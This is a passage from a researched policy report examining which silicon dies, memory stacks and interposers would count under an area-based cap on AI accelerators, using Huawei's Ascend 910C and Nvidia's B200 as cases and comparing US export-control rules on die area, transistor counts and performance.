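# Which silicon counts in a multi-die AI accelerator under an area-based cap

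## What an area cap measures and what an accelerator package contains

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. An area cap limits the total silicon area of such hardware, measured in square millimetres or in wafers, the round slices of silicon on which factories print circuits. A government could set a cap for its own companies, or states could agree on one by treaty. Either way, the cap needs a counting rule that specifies which pieces of silicon in an accelerator count toward the total, and with what weight.

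The counting rule has a large effect because a modern accelerator is assembled from many pieces of silicon. The Ascend 910C, the leading AI accelerator that the Chinese company Huawei sold in 2025, has about 1,330 mm² of silicon if only the two pieces that do the arithmetic count. It has several thousand if every layer of the memory beside them and the wiring layer underneath also count. The B200, from the American company Nvidia, has at least 1,600 mm² on the narrowest count and a similar spread. A cap of one million square millimetres would allow about 750 Ascend 910Cs on the narrowest count and perhaps a hundred on the widest.

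### From the wafer to the package

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, usually 300 mm across, and saws it into rectangles called dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" for both a single die and the complete device. The complete device, which holds one or more dies and which customers buy as one chip, is called a package.

A cap on wafers is not interchangeable with a cap on die area, because part of each wafer is wasted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that a 300 mm wafer has room for 120 dies of 456 mm², the size of the compute die in Huawei's first Ascend 910. Those dies cover about 77 per cent of the wafer's surface. The rest is lost to the wafer's edge and saw lines, and defects can reduce the usable area further.

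Dies also differ in purpose. Logic dies process data. A compute die carries the arithmetic units, and an input/output (I/O) die handles links to other chips, to the host computer or to memory. DRAM dies only store data, in cells that need constant refreshing, and memory companies make them on separate production lines.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its label, such as "7 nm", no longer corresponds to any one dimension on the die. Newer nodes fit more transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, into each square millimetre. In a planar transistor, the channel, which carries current, lies flat in the silicon surface. In a non-planar transistor, the channel rises above the surface as a fin (FinFET) or stacked sheets (gate-all-around), so the gate that switches the current can control it from several sides. Most processes of 16/14 nm and below use non-planar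 transistors, while mature nodes, roughly 28 nm and older, use planar ones.

The machine that prints a chip's circuits exposes a field of at most 33 by 26 mm, or 858 mm², which limits the area of an ordinary die. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) uses this reticle size in its models of accelerator packages. Designers who want more circuitry than one die can hold divide the design among several dies, or chiplets, and join them inside the package. They usually use an interposer, a layer, often of silicon, that lies under the dies and carries the wiring between them. A cheaper alternative is to put small silicon bridges only where two neighbouring dies meet.

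Interposers also connect the compute dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies on a base die that links them to the processor. Accelerators need HBM because their arithmetic units process data faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board can deliver it.

One package can contain very different kinds of silicon. *Occamy* (2025) describes a small research processor with two compute dies of 73 mm² each, made in a 12 nm FinFET (non-planar) process. Each die has its own stack of HBM, a type of DRAM. The dies and stacks all sit on a passive interposer, a piece of silicon made in a 65 nm process that holds wiring but no transistors.

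### Why anyone would count area

Anyone with an opened package and a ruler, or a photograph of known scale, can measure a die's area without information from its maker, as enthusiasts already do. After AMD showed its MI400 accelerator without a lid, Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) calculated that each of the accelerator's two large base dies measures about 747 mm².

Performance is harder to establish because the figure usually comes from the maker's own documents. Huawei's official peak rose from 320 to 400 TFLOPS (trillions of operations a second on 16-bit numbers) between the Ascend 910 and the 910B. CSET's study of these first two Ascend generations attributed half of the increase to a higher clock speed and a quarter to extra vector units. The remaining quarter came from Huawei counting only the matrix units in the first generation but also the vector units in the second. CSET also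 found two different clock speeds for the same 910B model in Huawei's documentation. These inconsistencies would affect a limit on claimed performance but not a limit on area. An area limit would also count cores that the maker has switched off, which matters because the 910B models range from 280 to 400 TFLOPS with between 20 and 25 active cores.

Area is a poor measure of how much computing silicon can do. NVIDIA (2024) lists 815 mm² and over 21 billion transistors for its Volta generation, and 814 mm² and over 80 billion for Hopper, the generation of the H100. That is nearly four times the transistors in almost the same area, two generations later. A fixed area cap would therefore loosen with each new process node unless it were lowered.

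An area cap also favours countries with access to better factories, such as those running the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's newest processes, because they can get more computing power from the same area. *Inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip*, Open Source Linux's expanded translation of a post by the analyst Lennart Heim, gives his estimate that the 910C reaches about 80 per cent of the H100's performance with about 60 per cent more logic area. That is about half the performance per square millimetre of logic. One remedy is to give silicon from denser processes more weight in the total, but setting the weights requires a judgement about performance, which counting area was supposed to avoid.

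This may be why a published proposal for a cap in square millimetres or wafers is hard to find. Treaty drafts count performance or computation instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its thresholds in FLOP, the number of operations a training run uses, and the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It* counts accelerators in H100-equivalents. The closest legal precedent is the US export-control regime, which divides a chip's performance by a die area that it defines for the purpose. An area cap is still largely hypothetical, and its details have to come from the hardware.

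### The parts of the Ascend 910C

Huawei's 910C accelerator has two identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical account of the system that links 384 of these accelerators. Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 for vector arithmetic.

The area of the Ascend 910C's two dies is known only indirectly, through its single-die predecessor, the 910B. XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the 910B's die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm in a published die photograph, or 665.61 mm². Two dies of that size total 1,331 mm². Epoch AI likewise gives about 665 mm² for each 910C die.

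Production figures give an independent check on the number of parts. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the 2.9 million dies Huawei obtained from TSMC would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which works only if each 910B has one die and each 910C has two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) matches 13 million HBM stacks to 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each.

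They also report that the 910C uses dies from both TSMC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC reportedly made the die in the photograph. There is no public information on whether TSMC's version has exactly the same dimensions, but any difference is probably small because the design fits the same package.

People often add an I/O die to this list for the 910C, apparently because the original Ascend 910 of 2019 had one. TechInsights, a firm that dismantles and analyses chips, reports that the 2019 device had a 456 mm² compute die and a separate 168 mm² I/O die called Nimbus, probably made in an older 12 nm or 16 nm process to save money. Tom's Hardware also lists two dummy dies, blank pieces of silicon that evened out the package.

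In the 910C, the links appear to have moved onto the compute dies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes each compute die as having seven transceivers for the network inside the system and an interface for the network between systems, and it mentions no I/O die. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the paper includes a logical diagram but no photograph of the opened package. TechInsights (2025) has analyzed the 910C's components but released the analyses only to subscribers.

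When CSET calculated how many first-generation dies fit on a wafer, it left out the Nimbus die because Nimbus was made on a "mature" 16 nm process. That made sense for a study of scarce 7 nm capacity, but as a counting rule it would have cut the package's counted logic silicon from 624 mm² to 456 mm². TSMC's 16 nm process also falls outside the mature nodes as defined above, because it uses non-planar transistors.

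Even less public information exists on the 910C's interposer. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C* reports that Heim expects each compute die to sit on its own silicon interposer, with an organic substrate (a miniature circuit board) connecting the two halves. Nobody has published the area of either interposer, but one that carries a compute die and four HBM stacks must be at least as large as those parts together, or roughly 1,000 to 1,100 mm² depending on the size of the stacks.

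The best public source for the size of an HBM stack is a talk by the Korean memory maker SK hynix. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that stacks measure 10 by 11 mm (about 110 mm²) in earlier generations and 12.4 by 11 mm in HBM4, the newest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech* instead assumes 85 mm², but notes that its calculation can't be confirmed.

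### The parts of the B200

Nvidia describes the B200, which uses its Blackwell architecture, as two reticle-limit GPU dies merged into one GPU, with 208 billion transistors made in TSMC's 4NP process and a total area of more than 1,600 mm². It has not released the size of each die. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts it at over 800 mm², and the reticle field limits it to 858 mm². The two dies therefore total between 1,600 and 1,716 mm², a range of about 7 per cent. Semiconductor Digest reports that TechInsights found the GPU die area nearly doubled from Hopper, which fits this range.

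TechInsights' teardown report *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two GPU dies of nearly reticle size and eight HBM3E stacks from SK hynix in a package taken from a server. Its summary lists no I/O die. Epoch AI's account of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, also suggests that Blackwell has none, since it describes Rubin as the design that moves I/O onto separate chiplets, freeing room on the compute dies for arithmetic. Blackwell's links to memory and to other GPUs must therefore occupy part of the 1,600 mm².

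The description "compute dies plus I/O dies plus memory" is wrong for the B200, on good evidence, and probably wrong for the 910C. It may fit the next generation, including Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI points to a purported image of the 950PR that shows two compute dies between what appear to be I/O dies.

The B200 also differs from the 910C in the silicon beneath its dies. TechInsights found that Nvidia had replaced the single large silicon interposer of its earlier accelerators with CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging method that uses local silicon bridges. No public source gives the number or area of the bridges, but they are certainly far smaller than a single interposer, which would have needed about 2,500 mm² to carry two dies and eight memory stacks. A rule that counts interposers would therefore add at least 2,000 mm² to Huawei's weaker chip and very little to Nvidia's stronger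 one.

Estimates of interposer size are questionable. Wccftech's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed* reports a packaging laboratory's figures for Rubin of 728 mm² for each GPU die and 2,194 mm² for the interposer. Two such dies and eight HBM4 stacks at SK hynix's dimensions need about 2,550 mm², which is more than the reported interposer area, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

The table sets out the parts of both packages and the kind of evidence behind each area.

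| Accelerator | Part and function | Number | Process | Area of one part | Basis of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Compute die: arithmetic and network links | 2 | 7 nm class, TSMC or SMIC | about 666 mm² | Die photograph of the 910B (Tom's Hardware) |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E stack: memory | 8 | DRAM, mostly 8 layers on a base die | 85–110 mm² seen from above | Estimate (Tom's Hardware; ServeTheHome) |
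| Ascend 910C | Silicon interposer: wiring | 2 expected | Not public | at least 1,000 mm² | Estimate from the parts it carries |
| Ascend 910C | Separate I/O die | None described | – | – | – |
| B200 | Compute die: arithmetic, memory and network links | 2 | TSMC 4NP | 800–858 mm² | Official total for both dies (NVIDIA); reticle limit |
| B200 | HBM3E stack: memory | 8 | DRAM, 8 layers on a base die | about 110 mm² seen from above | Estimate from SK hynix dimensions (ServeTheHome) |
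| B200 | Silicon bridge: wiring between dies | Not public | Not public | Not public | Teardown gives the type only (TechInsights) |
| B200 | Separate I/O die | None listed in teardown | – | – | – |

The layer counts are also inferred. Epoch AI describes Huawei's stockpile of Samsung memory, the source of most 910C stacks, as largely 8-high HBM2E. For the B200, Micron's *HBM3E Product Brief* lists 24 GB for an 8-high stack, and eight such stacks give the 192 GB usually quoted for the accelerator. TechInsights found SK hynix stacks, not Micron ones, but the same calculation applies if SK hynix used DRAM dies of the same capacity.

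### Footprint area and layer area

The table lists memory stacks by footprint, the area they cover when seen from above. A single die has only that area, but a stack also has the combined area of its dies, which is an order of magnitude larger.

Each HBM3E stack on the B200 measures 10 by 11 mm. Its footprint area, the area it covers regardless of how many layers it has, is 110 mm². Its layer area is the summed area of every die in it, including the base die. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an HBM stack has 9 or 13 layers, with 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of one base die. With 9 dies of about 110 mm² each, the layer area is about 990 mm². Each of the package's eight stacks then contains more silicon than the largest compute die a factory can print.

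Footprint area and layer area are both valid measures. Footprint area is the room a part takes up in the package, and an inspector can measure it from a photograph. Layer area reflects how much silicon the factories had to produce, because each layer began as a piece of its own wafer. The two are equal for dies placed side by side, but layer area is larger when dies are stacked.

Logic dies can also be stacked. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* compares two ways to double the compute dies and memory capacity of an accelerator. Placing the extra parts side by side takes a package of about seven reticle fields, or 6,000 mm², while stacking them takes about four, or 3,400 mm². A cap on footprint area would therefore count over 40 per cent less area for the stacked design.

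### Three questions for every part

Whether a part belongs in the total depends on whether it computes, whether designers could move functions onto it, and whether an inspector could measure it.

An area cap meant to limit arithmetic could count only the dies that compute and exclude DRAM and interposers, which do no arithmetic. Only part of a compute die is devoted to arithmetic, though. In Occamy, the small research processor, the groups of compute cores take up 39 per cent of each compute die, the memory interface 25 per cent and the link to the neighbouring die 11 per cent. The compute die of the original Ascend 910 also had 16 ordinary processor cores and a set of video decoders. Nobody proposes to measure arithmetic units one by one, so such a rule must include or exclude whole dies, and it will always count some silicon that moves data instead of processing it.

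Exempting a die from the cap encourages designers to move functions onto it. If the cap exempts I/O dies, a designer gains by moving every link off the compute die and filling the space with arithmetic units. Rubin already does this for commercial reasons. A passive interposer is hard to exploit this way because it has no transistors. A base die is easier to exploit. SK hynix presented a base die made in a logic process as one of its main routes to lower power consumption, and a die with logic transistors could in principle take on other work. An exemption that does no harm today can therefore become a loophole once engineers find a use for the exempt silicon.

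An inspector can easily measure the footprint of any die visible from above, but measuring the dies inside a stack is difficult. A stack's height doesn't reveal how many layers it has, because memory makers thin the dies to keep taller stacks within the same limit. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules* reports that the company's 12-layer stacks are exactly as high as its 8-layer ones, and AnandTech's *SK hynix Now Sampling 24GB HBM3 Stacks, Preparing for Mass Production* notes that Samsung claims the same for HBM2E. Memory capacity doesn't reveal the layer count either. SK hynix's 24 GB HBM3 stack has twelve DRAM layers and Micron's 24 GB HBM3E stack has eight, a difference of 440 mm² at 110 mm² a layer. An inspector who needs the layer count has to cut a sample open or trust the manufacturer's records.

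A die's function can be hard to identify even when its area is easy to measure. Chips and Cheese counted eight small dies beside the I/O dies on AMD's Venice server processor, but could say only that they were likely either structural silicon or capacitors that steady the power supply. Under a rule that counts working silicon and exempts blank silicon, a photograph would show the size of those eight dies but not whether they count toward the cap.

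## Which dies US export rules already count

The US export rule for AI chips counts the area of logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors and leaves out all other silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, wrote this definition for a calculation that divides by area. The definition may not work for an area cap, which adds up the areas of dies instead.

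### Performance density in entry 3A090

Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods that may need a US export licence, covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later, after learning that some chips the original entry did not cover could train AI models almost as well as the chips it covered (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). When commenters complained that the 2022 rule was too complex, the Bureau (2023) replied that the new text would also simplify the calculations.

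The first of the entry's two measures, total processing performance (TPP), is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. Datasheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is then the advertised TFLOPS times the bit length. A chip with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800. The exporter must add up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip handles several number formats, use the one that gives the highest total.

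Performance density is TPP divided by applicable die area, the total area in square millimetres of all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. The thresholds in the table come from the February 2025 correction to the rule named above, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the whole entry.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
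| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraph .a carries the stricter licence requirements. Neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

Die area therefore affects only chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. The slowest Ascend 910B model, at 280 TFLOPS, has a TPP of 4,480, just under the upper limit, but its 666 mm² die gives it a density of 6.7, which puts it in paragraph .a. The density test also stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones, because splitting lowers each chip's TPP but not its density. The Ascend 910C, with two of these dies, has a TPP of at least 8,960, and the B200's is higher still. Both exceed 4,800, so US classification of the largest packages has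 never depended on which of their dies count.

The definition appears to still be in force in December 2026. Its wording did not change between 2023 and February 2025, and a January 2026 licensing rule relies on the same technical note for its definition of TPP. The latest amendment took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe its new licence requirements for data centres, additional countries and chip factories, all of which still refer to 3A090. Neither reports a change to the density thresholds or to applicable die area, though summaries for clients could omit a small technical amendment.

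### The official answers of December 2023

The definition is one sentence long, and exporters soon asked how to apply it. One pointed out that the die size in a product specification might differ from the area the rule requires. The Bureau replied on 29 December 2023 in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023).

The exporter asked whether to subtract the area of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into a logic die beside the arithmetic units. The Bureau said to count the whole die, including the SRAM, so exporters don't have to measure separate blocks inside a die.

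For packages with several chiplets, the Bureau told exporters to count only those with non-planar transistors. It knew of no single die that combined planar and non-planar transistors, but offered to respond to concrete examples. The Bureau's definition can include dies that are commonly called mature. For example, the Nimbus I/O die would count, although CSET left it out of its wafer calculation as mature.

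The exporter also asked whether to count every level of a vertical structure or only the largest. For logic stacked on logic, the Bureau told exporters to count every level, so stacked logic counts by layer area. It excluded all the area of HBM because HBM "is memory, not logic", and did not rule separately on the base die. The Bureau does measure HBM sold separately, by its bandwidth per square millimetre of package or stack.

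Silicon interposers appear in these answers only as the part that chiplets sit on. A passive interposer has no transistors, so it cannot meet the definition.

### Adding area to lower the density

Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,000 (250 TFLOPS at 16 bits) and one non-planar die of 650 mm², about the size of the 910B's. Its performance density is 4,000 divided by 650, or 6.15. That is above the 5.92 threshold, so the chip falls under paragraph .a.

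Suppose the designer adds a planar die of 100 mm² to the package. If the rule counted that die, the density would fall to 4,000/750, or 5.33, and the chip would move to paragraph .b. Only about 26 mm² of extra silicon would be enough to get below 5.92, even if it did nothing useful.

Moving this chip from paragraph .a to paragraph .b would help the exporter, because under the 2025 text the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing is available for data-centre chips in .b but not in .a. With the exception, the exporter notifies the Bureau and waits up to 25 days instead of applying for a licence, though the Bureau can still demand an application. To leave 3A090 entirely, the chip would need a density below 1.6, which would take more than 2,500 mm² of counted silicon. If interposers counted, one of 1,900 mm² could supply the difference, and a package the size of the B200 would need a larger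 one than that.

The Bureau's answers don't explain why planar silicon is left out, but this arithmetic suggests a reason. Older silicon is cheap, and if the rule counted it, designers could add it just to bring the density below the threshold. The exclusion makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A designer can still lower the density to 5.33 within the rule by adding a 100 mm² I/O die made on a 16 nm FinFET process.

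### Why the same exclusion weakens a cap

The export rule uses area as a divisor, so a designer gains when more area counts, whereas under an area cap the designer gains when less does. The Bureau's documents do not discuss area caps, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the arithmetic of the two kinds of rule.

If the designer of the same chip moves 100 mm² of I/O circuits from the compute die to a separate planar die, the chip's TPP stays at 4,000 but its counted area falls from 650 to 550 mm². Under the export rule this works against the designer, because the chip's performance density rises from 6.15 to 7.27. But under a cap of one million square millimetres that also ignored planar silicon, the same change would raise the number of permitted chips from 1,538 to 1,818, and their total computing power by 18 per cent.

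The export rule also limits TPP, which an area cap does not. TPP includes every processing unit on the chip, whatever process it was made on, so arithmetic that a designer moves to a planar die still adds to TPP, even though that die's area is excluded from the density calculation. A chip made entirely of planar silicon would have an applicable die area of zero and no calculable density, but the TPP limit of 4,800 would still apply to it. Under an area cap with the same exclusion, that chip would count as zero area, so a country could build any number of them. Planar accelerators would be slow and use a lot of power, so the size of the loophole would depend on how much money and electricity the country was willing to use.

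The same reversal applies to all four of the Bureau's answers, but not always in the direction that weakens a cap.

| Official answer | Effect on an export classification | Effect in an area cap |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole logic die, including SRAM | Lowers the density, which helps the exporter | Raises the counted total, which tightens the cap |
| Leave out planar chiplets | Raises the density, which blocks cheap padding | Lowers the total, so designers gain by moving functions to planar dies |
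| Leave out HBM | Raises the density, which blocks padding with memory | Lowers the total, so memory is unlimited |
| Count every level of stacked logic | Lowers the density, which helps the exporter | Raises the total, which removes the advantage of stacking |

Stacking the 650 mm² compute die on a non-planar logic die of the same size that has no arithmetic units halves the density to 3.08. This helps an exporter, but under a cap the same rule would count 1,300 mm² instead of 650 mm². The drafters of a cap could therefore adopt the export rules' treatment of SRAM and stacked logic with little risk, but they would have to justify excluding planar dies and HBM on other grounds.

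US law already contains one way to narrow an exemption for older silicon. The rules attached to US subsidies for chip factories, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), regulate "legacy" semiconductors more lightly. Like 3A090, these rules draw a line at non-planar transistors, but they also deny legacy status to any semiconductor that uses advanced three-dimensional packaging, such as dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. A cap could borrow this packaging condition and exempt planar dies only where they are not stacked with other logic. That would stop designers from avoiding the cap by putting planar logic underneath a compute die, but they could still place it alongside.

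### Transistor count as a weighted area

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a different measure for chip factories and packaging firms, because these companies often cannot tell whether a customer's design exceeds the 3A090 thresholds. The Bureau noted that a customer may misstate the chip's performance, that contracts may prevent the factory from analysing the design file, and that performance is hard to work out even with the file. It added that another company may later assemble a modest die into a more powerful package. The Bureau concluded that its controls would work better with "verifiable technical metrics". It chose the process node, which a factory knows immediately, and the number of transistors, which the factory and the packaging firm can establish together.

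Under this rule, the Bureau presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip in paragraph .a when a factory or packaging firm seeks to export it. One way to rebut the presumption is an attestation from an eligible company that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but the Bureau set no figure for 2028. An earlier warning sign for factories was 50 billion transistors together with HBM, but the Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for chips from designers the Bureau has neither approved nor authorised.

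To estimate the transistor count, the company multiplies each die's area by the transistor density of its process, the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the results for every logic die in the package that meets the 16/14 nm or non-planar test. The estimate may be well above the true number because real dies rarely use the full density. In borderline cases, the company can instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

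This measure is an area total weighted by process, and the weights vary widely. By Nvidia's published figures, Volta averages about 26 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors would fill about 1,160 mm². Blackwell averages between 121 and 130 million, so 30 billion would fill only 230 to 250 mm². The official calculation would reach the limit at a smaller area still, because it uses the density the process can achieve, not the average on a finished die.

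A cap could use the same weights to keep its limit from loosening as processes improve. The Bureau's method avoids the objection to weighting in an area cap, because it doesn't require judging how fast a chip runs. But it does require an agreed density for every process, and Chinese factories might have reason to understate theirs. Transistor count is also an imperfect measure of performance, because SRAM uses many transistors but does no arithmetic.

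The transistor rule is a closer precedent for a cap than performance density is, because extra area moves a package towards the limit instead of away from it. The rule leaves out planar dies and memory, so a designer could reduce the count by moving circuits to an older process. The Bureau can tolerate this because the presumption is only a screening test, and a chip that passes it still has to meet the limits on TPP and density. The 30 billion limit also applies to each package, so it does not restrict how many smaller packages a company makes. An area cap would have to restrict that number without a second test behind it.

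### Recent limits that use no area

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and does not use die area. It applies to exports from the United States to China and Macau. The Bureau now reviews licence applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter meets further conditions. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both limits.

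Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with all its memory, whether that memory is HBM inside the package or separate chips outside it. The Bureau requires exporters to include in this total any DRAM bandwidth they do not report as part of the chip's links to other devices. Designers therefore cannot avoid the rule by moving memory elsewhere, as they could under an area rule that counted only some locations.

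One condition is that the total TPP of a product exported to China or Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The November 2026 rule also uses total TPP. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for covered chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each. When the Bureau limits a total amount of hardware, as an area cap would, it therefore adds up performance rather than silicon.

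It can do so partly because exporters need its permission. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity before they leave the country. A government that wanted to limit another country's domestic production would have no such checkpoint unless a treaty created one.

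## Compute dies, I/O dies and stacked logic

An area cap has no performance test or export licence to back it up, so its effect depends entirely on how die areas are added up. The simplest rule counts only the compute dies and adds up the areas of those in the same package. Under that rule, the Ascend 910C counts as 1,331 mm² and the B200 as 1,600 to 1,716 mm², so a cap of one million square millimetres would allow 751 Ascend 910Cs or between 582 and 625 B200s.

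### Why the limit has to apply to the total

A government could instead limit the size of each die, but a designer can meet that limit by splitting dies. Under a limit of 700 mm² per die, the 910C would pass and the B200 would fail. Nvidia could then split each of the B200's two dies into halves of about 400 mm² and connect the four pieces in one package. Huawei may be moving to four dies anyway. The market research firm TrendForce's *Huawei’s Quad-Chiplet 910D Reportedly Takes Shape with Advanced Packaging to Challenge NVIDIA* (2025) relays a report that Huawei has filed a patent for a four-chiplet design, probably for an accelerator called the Ascend 910D. Four dies the size of the 910C's would total 2,662 mm² in one package, with each die still below 700 mm².

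A limit on each package has the opposite weakness, because a designer can meet it by selling the dies separately. If the limit were 1,400 mm², Nvidia could put each B200 die in a package of its own. Links between packages are slower than links inside one, but Huawei already relies on them to make up for weaker chips. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), then Huawei's chairman, announced a system that joins up to 8,192 Ascend accelerators and, he said, works like a single computer. But Epoch AI points out that traffic between distant chips in this system passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together.

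Putting dies in separate packages or cutting them into smaller dies does not reduce their total area. Two 800 mm² dies add up to 1,600 mm² in one package or in two. Cutting them into four leaves 1,600 mm² plus a little extra for the new links between the pieces.

Unlike a limit on total area, a limit on the number of chips would also need a definition of "chip", and companies change theirs. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia announced its Rubin system as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. Xu used the earlier name when he said that Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's. That ratio is 8,192 Huawei packages, each with two compute dies, divided by 144 Nvidia dies. Counting packages on both sides would have given a ratio of about 114.

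Designers also split dies for commercial reasons, mainly to improve yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, by AMD engineers Loh and Swaminathan, gives the textbook formula yield = 1/(1 + DA)^N, where D is defect density, A is die area and N is a process constant. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. The paper cites an estimate that AMD saved about 40 per cent of the cost of a 32-core server processor by building it from 8-core dies instead of one large die.

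A cap on wafers would favour designs that split a large die into smaller ones, because smaller dies have higher yields. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a 137 mm² phone processor and calculates that the same defect density would give 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die. On the same assumptions, a 400 mm² die would yield about 35 per cent. A factory would have to process about 6,400 mm² of silicon to get one working 800 mm² die, but about 2,300 mm² to get two working 400 mm² dies. Both designs count as 800 mm² under a cap on finished dies, but a cap on wafers would allow almost three times as many of the split design. These yields are illustrative and leave out the partly defective dies that makers can still sell.

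Splitting a processor into two dies reduces speed. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's accelerators, reports that the link between the two dies of a 910C carries up to 540 gigabytes a second, about a third of the 1.6 terabytes a second at which each die reads its own memory. A designer under a cap on total area would still weigh the lost speed against the better yield of smaller dies, and the cap would not favour either choice.

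Exempting small dies would restore the incentive to split a chip into smaller ones. The drafters of a cap will probably want to leave out phones, and the easiest way is to ignore every die below, say, 150 mm². That would exempt the Kirin 9020 in Huawei's phones, which measures 137 mm² according to Epoch AI. But ten dies of 133 mm² have the same total area as the two in an Ascend 910C, and an accelerator built from them would have no counted area. The drafters would need another test to separate phones from accelerators, such as total performance or intended use.

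### Disabled cores and memory on the die

Chipmakers often switch off defective cores and sell the rest of the die. *StrataCL* describes 24 active AI cores on each 910C die, while the best 910B model has 25. If the two products use the same die design, as the evidence on size suggests, each 910C die has at least one core switched off.

If the cap counts whole dies, every 910B model uses 666 mm² of it. A cap of one million square millimetres would allow about 1,500 such dies. Together they would deliver about 420 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) if all were the slowest model, at 280 TFLOPS each, and about 600 PFLOPS if all were the fastest, at 400 TFLOPS each. A maker under a binding cap would therefore prefer to put only its best dies into accelerators and scrap or divert the others.

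The case for discounting dead cores is that they do no arithmetic, and counting them penalises the country with the weaker factories. CSET gave low yields at SMIC as one of two likely explanations for the smaller number of cores in the second Ascend generation. A discount would be hard to enforce because a photograph of a die shows its cores but not which of them work. Inspectors would need to test individual units or rely on the maker. A maker could also gain by declaring good cores defective and turning them on later. Counting the whole die avoids these problems but makes the cap somewhat stricter for factories with low yields.

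A cap can reasonably count a compute die whole, including its SRAM, as the US export rules do. The 2019 Ascend 910 had 84 MB of SRAM on its compute die, including 32 MB shared by all the cores, according to TechInsights. *StrataCL* describes buffers inside every core of the 910C and engines that move data between those buffers and the HBM. SRAM therefore lies among the arithmetic units, and subtracting it would require measuring many small blocks in each core. It also contributes to speed, because the arithmetic units stand idle when data arrives late.

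### When I/O leaves the compute die

When a compute die has its own links to memory and to other chips, the area of those links counts toward the total. If the designer moves the links to a separate I/O die, their area counts only if the rule includes I/O dies.

Designers had good reasons to move I/O onto separate dies before anyone considered an area cap. Loh and Swaminathan explain that many I/O circuits shrink little or not at all on newer processes, because the external connections determine their size, while each square millimetre of a newer process costs more. AMD therefore built its second-generation EPYC server processor from eight small dies of cores on a 7 nm process and one large I/O die on a cheaper 12 nm process. Patil (2026), in *System Architecture Beyond the Die With Advanced Packaging as the Scaling Factor*, writes that analog circuits and some kinds of memory are also more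 economical on older processes.

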